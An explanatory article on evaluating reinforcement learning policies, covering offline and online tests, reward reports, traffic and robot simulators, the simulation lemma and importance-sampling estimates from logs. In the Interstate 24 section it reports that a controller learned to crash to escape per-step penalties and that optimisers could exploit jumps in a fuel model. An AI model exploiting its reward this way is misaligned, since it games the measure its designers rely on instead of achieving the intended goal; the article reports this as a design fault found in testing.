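# Evaluating reinforcement learning systems before and after deployment: offline and online, static and dynamic evaluation

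## What is evaluated, and the two distinctions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from a numerical signal, called the reward, that follows its actions. Engineers have used it to play Go and chess, cool data centres, recommend videos and tune chatbots on people's ratings. Evaluating such a system means finding out how well it acts and what other effects its actions have, both before release and while it runs. Methods include simulators, calculations on old records, and experiments on a small share of real users. They differ in cost, in the risk to the people involved, and in how much a good result proves.

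### Policy, reward and value

For each user, LinkedIn keeps a queue of phone notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. At fixed intervals, a program decides whether to send the notification at the head of the queue or leave it there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) treats this decision as a reinforcement learning problem. LinkedIn's engineers have since worked on other designs, such as the one in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), but the 2022 system is simple enough to illustrate the main terms.

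At every step the program observes a *state*, a summary of the user's situation that includes how many unseen notifications the app's badge shows, when the user last visited, and how many notifications arrived over the past week. It takes one of two *actions*, SEND or NOT-SEND. The *reward* is a visit to the site before the next step. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and it may involve chance (for example, send with probability 0.7). *Deployment* is using a policy with real users or in a real physical system.

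What designers want to know about a policy π is its *value*, the total reward they can expect it to collect. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step that counts (the horizon), and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that could happen while π chooses the actions. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1.

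Suppose a hasty policy sends all its notifications at once. The user visits at steps 0 and 1, then loses patience, turns notifications off and does not visit again through step 7. A patient policy produces visits at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7. With γ = 0.9, the hasty policy is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the patient one 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.70. With γ = 0.5, the hasty policy is better, at 1.5 against 0.66. A claim that one policy beats another is therefore incomplete without a discount factor and a horizon. Notification systems face this conflict in practice. Yuan and colleagues warn that frequent messages can bring people back within hours but drive them away over weeks, and *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about greedy sending.

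### Why a held-out test set is not enough

The standard way to test a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, is to run it on labelled examples held back from training and count its mistakes. The label it gives one example does not change the next example. A policy has no such fixed set of test examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that measuring the true value of a learned policy usually requires interaction with its environment.

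In the notification queue, for example, a log of past decisions contains only the outcome of the action that the old policy took at each moment. If the old policy held a message back at nine in the morning, nobody knows whether the user would have come if it had been sent. Sending it would also have raised the badge count, so the program would have faced a different state at the next step and might have made a different choice there too. After a few steps, the new policy may be in situations that the log does not contain. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, for policies learned entirely from old data, unfamiliar actions lead to states where value estimates are unreliable, and the errors compound.

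Accurate prediction does not close the gap. LinkedIn's earlier system used a model that predicted the chance of a visit within some period, with and without a notification, and sent the message when

$$\frac{P(\text{visit}\mid\text{send}) - P(\text{visit}\mid\text{not send})}{P(\text{visit}\mid\text{not send})} > \tau$$

At τ = 0 the system sends a message whenever the short-term gain is positive, which Yuan and colleagues thought would almost surely annoy people. With a higher τ, the system holds messages back for a better moment. Engineers could not learn the threshold along with the model, so they tuned it in live experiments that typically took one to three weeks. Better predictions did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

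Training a policy by reinforcement learning to improve on an old one does not guarantee that it will. The same team trained 128 policies on one set of simulated data, varying only technical settings such as the learning rate and network size, and then ran each policy in the simulator. Only 38 collected more reward than the policy that had produced the data. The simulator was simplified, and the proportion would surely differ elsewhere.

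Classification is a special case of the reinforcement learning problem. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) describes supervised learning, which is how most classifiers are trained, as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step and accuracy as the reward. Longer horizons introduce feedback.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish control, behaviour and exogenous feedback. They explain the three types with everyday examples in a blog post, *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022).

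In control feedback, the state determines the action through a fixed rule. For example, a thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is cold. In behaviour feedback, collected data changes the rule itself. A "smart" thermostat adjusts its own settings based on past temperatures, and heats more aggressively in winter. Exogenous feedback is change in the wider domain that the deployed system causes but its model leaves out. For example, a news recommender that optimises for clicks gives editors a reason to write clickbait headlines.

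The three kinds of feedback require different tests. Control feedback appears in any test that lets the policy act repeatedly, even inside a simulator. Behaviour feedback appears only if the system keeps learning during the test. Exogenous feedback takes the longest to appear, because editors, competitors and neighbours need time to notice the system and adapt to it. Before release, testers can at best guess what these people will do. A designer could in principle include such effects in the model, but Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice, since the system would need very rich observations and a very long planning horizon.

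### The reward report and its four evaluation questions

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose the *reward report*, a document that records what a system optimises, how its designers evaluated it and what has changed since. It builds on model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. They class both as accounts written after the fact, whereas a reward report is started before deployment and revised afterwards. The template has six parts: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's place among institutions and affected people, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance, which includes the schedule for later reviews.

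The evaluation part consists of four questions. LinkedIn's notification system can supply answers to most of them.

The *evaluation environment* is where the designers test the system, and where relevant train it, before deployment. A description of a simulator should include the underlying model and the ranges of its parameters. LinkedIn's simulator, for example, advanced in four-hour steps. Notifications arrived at random, at a rate that depended on the time and the day of the week, and a simulated user's chance of visiting depended only on the badge count and how active that user generally was. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that assessment environments are often simplified approximations of deployment, and tests how much that matters in a toy navigation task. The assessment took place on an open field, and the deployment on a grid with obstacles and half the step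 size. An evaluator trained alongside the policy still learned to predict the policy's value in deployment from its behaviour in the assessment. However, the mismatch was moderate, and the experimenters knew what it was.

*Offline evaluations.* What were the results, and would other choices of states, observations or actions have produced different behaviour? At LinkedIn, the results were estimates of each candidate policy's total reward. The team computed them from one week of logged decisions using importance weighting, which gives more weight to the recorded decisions that the new policy would be more likely to make.

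*Evaluation validity.* How far do those results support conclusions about the deployed system? What do the designers now know about its online performance, and has it done anything unexpected? The LinkedIn paper acknowledges that the team trained and tested within a single week. The effect on engagement over a year, for example, is therefore unknown, even though long-term engagement was the reason for using reinforcement learning.

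*Performance standards.* Which standards of performance and safety must the system meet, where do they come from, and how does anyone verify them? This question seems the hardest to answer. Gilbert and colleagues filled in four sample reports, for the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the film recommender MovieLens, the game-playing system MuZero and an imagined traffic controller. For MovieLens and MuZero, the entry under standards is "N/A". For the traffic controller, it is the average state of the traffic before the controller was introduced. The samples show what a patient author can report using the template, but they are not evidence that companies would fill it in as fully.

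### Offline or online, static or dynamic

Alongside the four questions, Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to distinguish evaluation in a simulation (*offline*) from evaluation on real users (*online*), and procedures that rely on a fixed dataset (*static*) from those that evolve over time (*dynamic*). They cover both distinctions in a single sentence and do not combine them.

The two distinctions are more useful with slightly wider definitions. An evaluation is online if the policy acts on real users or the live system, and offline if it does not. Offline evaluation therefore includes tests in simulation, on logged data, on test sets and with paid testers. An evaluation is static if its test material and procedure stay fixed, and dynamic if either changes in response to the system or the world. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of evaluation.

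| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Prediction error on a fixed file of film ratings | A simulator test set that grows with each failure |
| **Online** | An A/B test with fixed metrics | Live monitoring whose metrics the operators revise |

MovieLens, a website that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, belongs in the offline and static cell. It predicts how each user would rate each film and orders its lists mainly by those predictions. One of its tests is the root-mean-square error on a file of past ratings,

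$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} \left(\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui}\right)^2}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave film $i$, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction, and the sum runs over the $N$ ratings in the file. One such file covers January 1995 to March 2015. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare two recommenders on exactly equal terms. But people rate only films that they have watched and that appeared on their pages, so the file carries traces of the recommenders that were running when users filled it, and no rating in it will ever respond to a new recommendation.

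An offline test is dynamic if, for example, engineers add every scenario in which a policy has failed to the set that the next policy must pass. The sample report on traffic contains a related story about a controller that advises automated cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The deployed controller collects less reward than predicted in simulation, and the engineers conclude that their simulated road of 500 metres is too short for normal driving patterns to develop. They extend it to 800 metres and retrain. The test now matches the real road more closely, but scores from before the change are no longer directly comparable with later ones.

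An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. Yuan and colleagues ran one for a full week, comparing the new notification policy with the old one on four metrics. Under the new policy, sessions on the site rose by 0.30 per cent although the number of notifications fell by 3.49 per cent. Clicks per notification rose by 4.53 per cent, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often. All four differences were statistically significant. The test provided direct evidence about real people, which none of the team's simulations could, but only on those four metrics and for that week.

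The traffic example also illustrates online, dynamic evaluation. Some weeks after the extension of the simulated road, officials notice that the controller holds back diesel vehicles near the exit. They add diesel throughput and congestion to the *oversight metrics*, the quantities they monitor that are not part of the reward. The next review shows a marked decline in diesel traffic at the exit, but nobody acts on it. Then residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles now driving through their streets. The episode is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it illustrates a form of exogenous feedback that metrics chosen before launch would probably have missed. It also shows that revising the metrics helps little if no decision depends on them.

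### What the words mean elsewhere

Other authors define offline and online evaluation differently, so readers comparing papers need to check which definitions each paper uses. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) uses "offline evaluation" only for work with logged data and treats simulation and real-world trials as two further categories. Yuan and colleagues also call their estimates from logs offline, but they describe runs in their simulator as "online evaluation", presumably because the policy interacts with the simulator.

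*Position* (2026), a paper on the use of simulators in research, applies "online" and "offline" to learning. The online return is the reward that a system collects while it is still learning, and the offline return comes from a separate run of a fixed policy. If a controller learns to set doses while it runs a plant, its exploratory mistakes can damage the plant. The online return includes the effect of those mistakes and the offline return does not, so the paper favors the online return when a simulator stands in for learning in deployment. "Offline reinforcement learning" means training on a fixed set of data, and a policy trained this way can still be tested online. One of the notification papers uses "offline notifications" for messages that a server generates in batches.

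The sample reward reports also use the terms loosely. In the report on BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, "offline" covers both conversations with paid crowdworkers before release and the later processing of votes and chats from the public. In the MuZero report, the distinction nearly disappears because "the simulator is reality": the rules of chess are the same in the computer as on the board.

The BlenderBot case also shows that offline evaluation can take place after deployment. Analysts can study logs for as long as a system runs, without exposing anyone to a new policy. Online tests often take place before the general launch. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025) describes a test in which engineers used a new way of representing the site's members on 6 per cent of live notification traffic, with another 8 per cent as the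 control group.

"Static" can describe either the test or the system under test. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies the word both to a dataset and to a policy that no longer changes. A static system can still need a dynamic evaluation, because a chatbot's parameters may stay frozen while its users find new things to do with it. A changing system can also be given a static evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system, built on the Horizon platform, whose first policy learned entirely from the logs of the system it was to replace. Estimates from those logs determined which policies were tested live. The best policy then served a fraction of the traffic and was retrained every day on the data it generated. In the A/B comparison, the new policy at first did no better than the old one, but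 it pulled ahead as more of its training data came from its own decisions. An experimenter who stopped the test in the early days would have reported no difference, which would have been correct for the policy at that time but not for the later, retrained version.

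## Testing a policy in simulation

A simulator is a program that replaces the environment. It takes the current state and the policy's action, and returns a reward and the next state. Engineers can run a policy in it for thousands of hours, let it crash, and restart from the same moment, without involving users. They learn how the policy behaves in the simulator. The difference between that and its behaviour in the real system is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

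To test a policy in simulation, engineers usually build a model of the environment or learn one from data, calibrate it on records of the real system, run the policy in it, measure the results, and vary the model's parameters to see whether the results still hold. One project on an American motorway completed all five steps before deploying its policy on the road.

### A simulator for Interstate 24

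In dense traffic, small variations in how people drive can grow into stop-and-go waves that travel back through the cars behind and waste fuel. CIRCLES, a consortium of university and industry researchers, wanted to damp these waves with a small number of cars that leave larger gaps and drive more evenly. In November 2022 it tested 100 such cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues based the imagined traffic controller in their sample report on Project Flow, earlier simulation software from the same line of research, developed at Berkeley.

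The team had previously simulated whole stretches of freeway with hundreds or thousands of interacting cars. Those simulations ran slowly and needed careful calibration of the road, the lane changes and the driving style. For Interstate 24, the team built a one-lane simulator around recordings of real drives. A car with instruments drove a 14.5-kilometre stretch at various times of day and in various traffic, and logged its speed and acceleration, the relative speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these drives, and one automated car and typically 24 simulated human drivers follow it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training on only four recordings that contained traffic waves, cut into 50-second pieces, was faster than training on all the recordings and still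 produced a controller that worked on recordings it had not seen.

The simulated humans follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for a driver's acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and $s$ is the gap to the car in front. The gap the driver wants, $s^*$, grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how hard the driver accelerates and how soon the acceleration tapers off. The team chose parameters at which a small disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, because this happens in real traffic and a controller can learn to smooth waves only if they form in the simulation.

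Testing early controllers in simulation exposed faults in the reward before anyone rode in a real car. The first version received a penalty at every step for fuel use and hard acceleration, and it learned to crash because crashing prevented further penalties. The second version still crashed, and most of its variants worsened fuel economy. For the third, the team lengthened the horizon and penalized the controller for the fuel used by the whole line of cars rather than just its own, and the crashes stopped.

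The optimiser could also exploit the fuel model in a subtler way. An accurate model of one car's engine has jumps where the gearbox shifts, and an optimiser can exploit them with unsteady driving that saves fuel only in that car. The team smoothed out the jumps, which made the model less accurate for any single vehicle but more useful for simulating traffic made up of many.

The team changed the design again after simulating different traffic conditions. One candidate controller raised simulated fuel economy from 33.6 to 36.6 miles per gallon at a bottleneck, and from 37.9 to 49.4 when a shock wave passed through. In free-flowing traffic, however, it cut average speed by 34 per cent, which drivers would not accept. The team therefore used it only below 60 miles per hour and another controller above that speed. In one congested scenario, with 4 per cent of the cars automated, the combination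 improved fuel economy by 9.1 per cent.

Engineers can also add random disturbances during training. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment on a scaled-down testbed in which a policy trained with noise in its observations and actions cut travel time at a roundabout by 5 per cent compared with a policy trained without noise. In follow-up work, researchers replaced the random noise with disturbances chosen by an adversary and got better results.

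### How small errors accumulate

A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a simulator's estimate of a policy's value can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work on exploration published in 2002. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it takes the following form, which also appears in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026):

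$$\left|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V(\pi)$ is the policy's value in the real system and $\hat V(\pi)$ is its value in the simulator, both over an unlimited horizon. $e_R$ is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any state and action. $e_P$ is its largest error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. For example, if a user visits with probability 0.30 and the simulator uses 0.31, the probability of not visiting is also off by 0.01, so the error is 0.02.

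An error in the simulator's reward changes the estimated return by at most $e_R$ at each step, or $e_R/(1-\gamma)$ in total after discounting. An error in the next state can have a larger effect, because every later reward may then be wrong as well. At each step the simulator misplaces at most $e_P/2$ of the probability, and the return from that point on can be wrong by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Because this can happen at every step, the bound on the total error has a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon and notes that the error in the return due to transition errors grows with its square.

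Suppose the rewards are exactly right, $e_P$ is 0.02 and $R_{\max}$ is 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy can collect a discounted reward of at most 10, and the lemma limits the error to 0.9. With γ = 0.99, it can collect at most 100, but the error limit is 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger γ gives more weight to distant rewards.

These figures are worst cases, and for long horizons the lemma exaggerates even the worst case. It counts misplaced probability afresh at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr follow the overlap instead, the share of probability on which the simulator and the real system still agree. At least $1-e_P/2$ of it survives each step. With $e_P$ = 0.02, at least 90 per cent is left after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred. For correct rewards and $R_{\max}$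 = 1, this gives

$$\left|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma\,(1-e_P/2)}$$

which comes to 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of systems that reaches this limit, so no tighter limit holds without further assumptions. In one system, a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever. In the other, the machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, after which it earns nothing. If the real machine can break down and the simulated one cannot, the simulator predicts a value of 100 at γ = 0.99, while the true value is about 50. An engineer calibrating the simulator could easily miss the difference, since a recording of 50 steps has a 60 per cent chance of containing no breakdown.

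Most simulators should do far better than this limit, because their errors partly cancel or concern situations that the policy seldom enters. But $e_P$ is the largest error anywhere, which no one can measure in a system with millions of states, so the lemma is more useful for judging how accurate a simulator must be over a long horizon than for certifying a given simulator. The lemma also covers only a policy fixed in advance. Engineers usually test many policies and keep the one that scores best, which may be one whose performance the simulator overestimates while underestimating that of a better policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real one by up to twice the limit.

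For machines governed by deterministic physical laws, sensitivity to small differences matters more than probability. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a limit for this case that contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where λ is the most that a small difference between two states can be multiplied by in one step, including the effect of the policy's reaction. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.8 if differences halve at every step and 100 if they can grow by a tenth. The limit no longer applies if they can grow by more than about a ninth. Small differences plausibly grow when a gripper closes on a thin handle, because a millimetre can make the difference between holding and slipping.

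### Recordings that cannot react

Some tests that look like simulation only play back a recording. In an *open-loop* test of a driving system, the policy receives a series of recorded camera images, and the tester compares its steering with the recorded driver's. The next image is the same whatever the policy chooses. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy controls a real or simulated car, so its steering determines what it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheap and safe, and for years they were the usual way to assess systems that learn by imitating drivers.

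Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, examined how well a model's error on recorded drives predicts how well it drives in simulation. They trained driving models in CARLA, a simulated town with traffic and pedestrians, on up to 80 hours of driving by an automated expert. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) puts the number of models at 45. The models differed in the amount and kind of training data, the size of the network and other settings. The researchers measured each model's steering error on recorded drives. They also had each model attempt 25 trips in the simulator, and noted how many it finished and how far it went between infractions such as collisions. Steering error correlated only weakly with driving performance. Models with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove, and some with a very low error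 drove catastrophically.

Averaging the size of a model's errors hides their direction. Two models can both be off by one degree on average, but one that errs to the left and right in turn wobbles along its lane, while one that always errs to the left leaves the road. This difference does not appear in a recording, because the recorded car is back in the middle of the lane in every frame, whatever the model would have done. Codevilla and colleagues predicted driving quality better by adding images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to each side, which resemble the view from a car that has begun to turn away. Changing the error measure also helped, for example by giving more weight to errors at high speed or adding errors up over time. Their best measures correlated with driving quality over 60 per cent better than the usual squared error did.

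*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison between open-loop scores and driving performance with more varied measures and harder urban manoeuvres, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. A metric that uses the model's own uncertainty to identify moments where a mistake is likely improved the correlation by over 13 per cent compared with earlier metrics. Both studies measured driving performance mainly in a simulator, so they are good evidence that recordings predict simulated driving poorly. It would be surprising if recordings predicted real driving much better.

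Comparing a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a recorded human makes little sense. A car meant to dissolve traffic waves, for example, would score highest by exactly reproducing the human driving that causes them.

The Interstate 24 simulator combines the two types. The lead car follows a recording and never reacts, while every car behind it does. This is a sensible compromise because drivers respond mostly to the car in front of them and seldom to the one behind. It fails when the automated car influences other lanes. Leaving a large gap encourages drivers in neighbouring lanes to cut in, but a one-lane recording doesn't include those cars. The team therefore added a model of lane changes, fitted to data, to check that the controllers could handle them.

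### The week on the road

By the time of the road test, the project had found energy savings in several simulations. Its 2020 plan for the US Department of Energy had made a reduction in simulated energy use a condition for continuing. Before the large test, the team had driven four automated cars on the same motorway, with savings of about 11 per cent in simulation. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023), on a method that became part of the final system, reports average savings of over 15 per cent in simulated congestion with 4 per cent of cars automated. The figures differ partly because the controllers and the simulated traffic differ, so none of them is a forecast of the savings on a particular day.

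*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system. A central program, the speed planner, collected traffic data and sent target speeds over the mobile network to a fleet of Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas. A controller in each car then determined how the car followed its target. The reinforcement learning controller ran on the Nissans, where it could change only two settings of the factory cruise control, the maximum speed and the following distance. Other controllers in the fleet were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment as a whole did not test a single learned policy.

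Most of the faults the team recorded during the week had little to do with its model of traffic. On Monday, in a trial with five cars, the cruise control responded late to commands, and the set speed jumped to 59 miles per hour when a car had stopped. The software also had trouble telling which way a car was heading, because noise in the satellite position of a stationary car looked like movement in the wrong direction. Bad weather cancelled Tuesday's main run. On Wednesday the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday a database query grew until the server answered slowly or not at all. Friday was the first day of the main run with no recorded problems. The simulator also could not judge comfort, and after drivers complained, the team restricted the set speed to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's recent average.

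To measure the effect on other traffic, the researchers used 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway. These produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, though one journey was often split into several tracks. The researchers estimated each vehicle's fuel consumption from its type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road, so the fuel figures from the road also depend on a model.

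Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is not knowing what traffic would have been like that morning without the automated cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a comparison with the days before to isolate the cars' effect, so they compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active automated car. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower close behind an automated car than farther back. Among slower vehicles on Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 29 per cent smaller within 300 metres of an automated car than between 300 and 600 metres.

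This fits the idea that the cars smoothed traffic, but other explanations remain. Vehicles close behind automated cars also drove more slowly on average, and a slower car generally burns less fuel per second, with or without waves. The team also did not randomly assign drivers to places in the queue, and it calls the findings preliminary. The test made it more likely that the simulator had the direction of the effect right. However, it produced no measured saving to compare with the simulated 9 per cent, so it does not show how large the sim-to-real gap was. The team describes the gap as minimal based on the earlier four-car test, after which it replayed the real drives in the simulator. That check is useful but much narrower than measuring how much fuel the human drivers behind would save.

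### Robot arms

A robot arm is easier to study because researchers can put the objects back on the table and try again. The policies in these comparisons mostly learned by imitating demonstrations, but the question about the simulator is the same. Researchers also need simulators for practical reasons. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), errors on training or test data poorly predict whether a manipulation policy will succeed, and showing that one policy beats another takes a burdensome number of real trials.

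*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes made to look like particular real test scenes. The paper compares the success rates of the same policies in both settings, using the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation. The correlation is 1 if the real and simulated rates lie on a rising straight line. The rank violation measures how often the simulator puts pairs of policies in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose real success rates differ more. If three policies succeed in 80, 50 and 45 per cent of real trials and in 60, 30 and 40 per cent of simulated ones, the simulator has swapped the last two. Their real success rates differ by only 5 points, so the violation averages just 3.3 points across the three policies, and the correlation is still 0.89.

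SIMPLER did well by these standards. On the tasks from the BridgeData V2 dataset, it ranked all the policies correctly on every task but one. Success rates changed the most for a few policies that were more sensitive to the difference between rendered and real images.

Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates match real ones. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would get a perfect score on both. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The researchers also paired simulated and real episodes, and 56 to 91 per cent of pairs had the same outcome, depending on the policy. In 57 of the remaining pairs the robot succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real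 plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it. Many simulated objects were also smaller than the real ones.

*SO-101 Bench* concludes that a success rate in simulation should be read as an upper limit on real performance, while comparisons between policies carry over. However, some simulators can underestimate real performance. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without any simulated data placed glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts and never in simulation. Across general tasks, real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.96, but adding three precision tasks reduced it to 0.74. These correlations compare different tasks for one policy, so they indicate which tasks the simulator reproduces well, but not whether it would rank two policies correctly. Similar success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. On another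 task, the policy did well in both settings, but it worked smoothly on the real table and behaved differently in the simulator.

Engineers build most simulators of this kind by hand, from geometry and physics. Another approach is to train a neural network on recorded robot interactions to predict what will happen next. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests one such simulator on four tasks, including pushing a block, threading a rope and picking up a mug. The researchers ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions per task. Simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones but were slightly higher. However, all the starting positions came from the range of situations the simulator was trained on, so the experiment does not show what happens when a policy does something new and takes the simulator outside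 that range.

Twenty attempts is also a small sample. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 11 percentage points, so two policies that differ by 10 points could easily swap ranks if the researchers repeated only the real trials. Simulated results can therefore correlate strongly with real ones across policies ranging from half-trained to good, even if the simulator cannot tell which of the two best policies is better. *Contact-Anchored Policies* makes the related point that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn steady gains made in the simulator during development into real ones. Its approach is to generate many varied scenes for a single task, so that a policy is less likely to fit the quirks of any one scene.

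So simulation seems well suited to discarding bad robot policies and poorly suited to predicting how often a good one will succeed.

### Simulated users

In recommender research, the part of the environment that needs simulating is the user. A program receives a list of films or a notification and returns a rating, a click or a visit. It has to model the user's tastes and perhaps moods, whereas the simulated drivers on Interstate 24 only had to keep their distance from the car in front.

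A simulator may leave out a great deal about real users. In LinkedIn's notification simulator, for example, users respond only to the badge count and their own general level of activity. They never get annoyed, so no policy could drive them away by sending too many notifications. The simulator was still useful for comparing learning methods under known conditions, a more modest purpose than predicting how members would react.

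A more realistic simulated user is harder to check, because the logs contain reactions only to what the old system showed. Suppose that viewers in the logs watched 30 per cent of the documentaries recommended to them, and that the old recommender never offered more than three in a row. One simulated user always has a 30 per cent chance of watching a documentary. Another has the same chance for the first five in a row, then gets bored and has a 5 per cent chance of watching each one after that. Both match the logs. If a new policy recommends ten documentaries in a row, the first user watches 3 of them on average and the second watches 1.75. If either user would watch 2.5 items from a more varied list of ten, the new policy is better than the varied list for the first user and worse for the second. More data from the old recommender would not show which simulated user is more accurate.

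Researchers can reset a robot and repeat a trial, but they cannot make a person forget a list of films, so they cannot pair a simulated and a real episode from the same starting point. They can compare group averages in a live experiment, but a simulator may get the average right for one policy because its errors cancel, and those errors may not cancel for the next policy. The test can also be circular if a team fits the simulated users and the policy to the same logs, using the same description of what people like. The policy will then score well partly because it shares the simulator's mistakes. The same concerns apply when a language model plays the user in tests of a chatbot.

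*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also describes this problem in general terms, with a second version of the simulation lemma. This version uses the model's error on its training data, which engineers can at least estimate, instead of the largest error anywhere. But it adds a term to the limit for the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. A simulator fitted to logs is therefore most trustworthy for policies that behave much like the old one, which designers have the least need to simulate.

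## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

A running system records the state, action, reward and next state for each decision. The policy that made these decisions is called the *logging policy*. *Off-policy evaluation* uses its records to estimate the value of a different policy, the *target policy*, which may never have run. LinkedIn's engineers scored their candidate notification policies this way before any of them reached users.

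The simplest versions need no model of how people behave, but their estimates depend on how much of the target policy's behaviour the log contains.

### Changing the probabilities

Suppose a program sends each user one reminder, in the morning (action A) or in the evening (action B), and the reward is 1 if the user responds. The logging policy μ picks A 90 per cent of the time. The target policy π would pick it only 20 per cent of the time. The average reward in the log estimates the value of μ. To get at the value of π, one can rewrite the expected reward in a state $s$:

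$$V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)=\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,q(s,a)$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying and dividing by μ leaves the total unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over actions that the logging policy takes, and the log is a sample of those actions. It is therefore enough to multiply each logged reward by the weight $w=\pi/\mu$ and take the average over the $n$ records:

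$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Another name is inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. A log of 100 reminders might look like this:

| Action | Logging policy | Target policy | Weight | Records | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (morning) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 90 | 27 |
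| B (evening) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The estimate is (27 × 0.222 + 5 × 8)/100 = 0.46, against a logged average of 0.32. The target policy looks much better. But the ten evening records supply 40 of the 46 weighted responses, and one response more or fewer among them would move the estimate by 0.08. The *effective sample size* gives a rough idea of how many records from the target policy itself would be equally informative:

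$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{644}\approx 15.5$$

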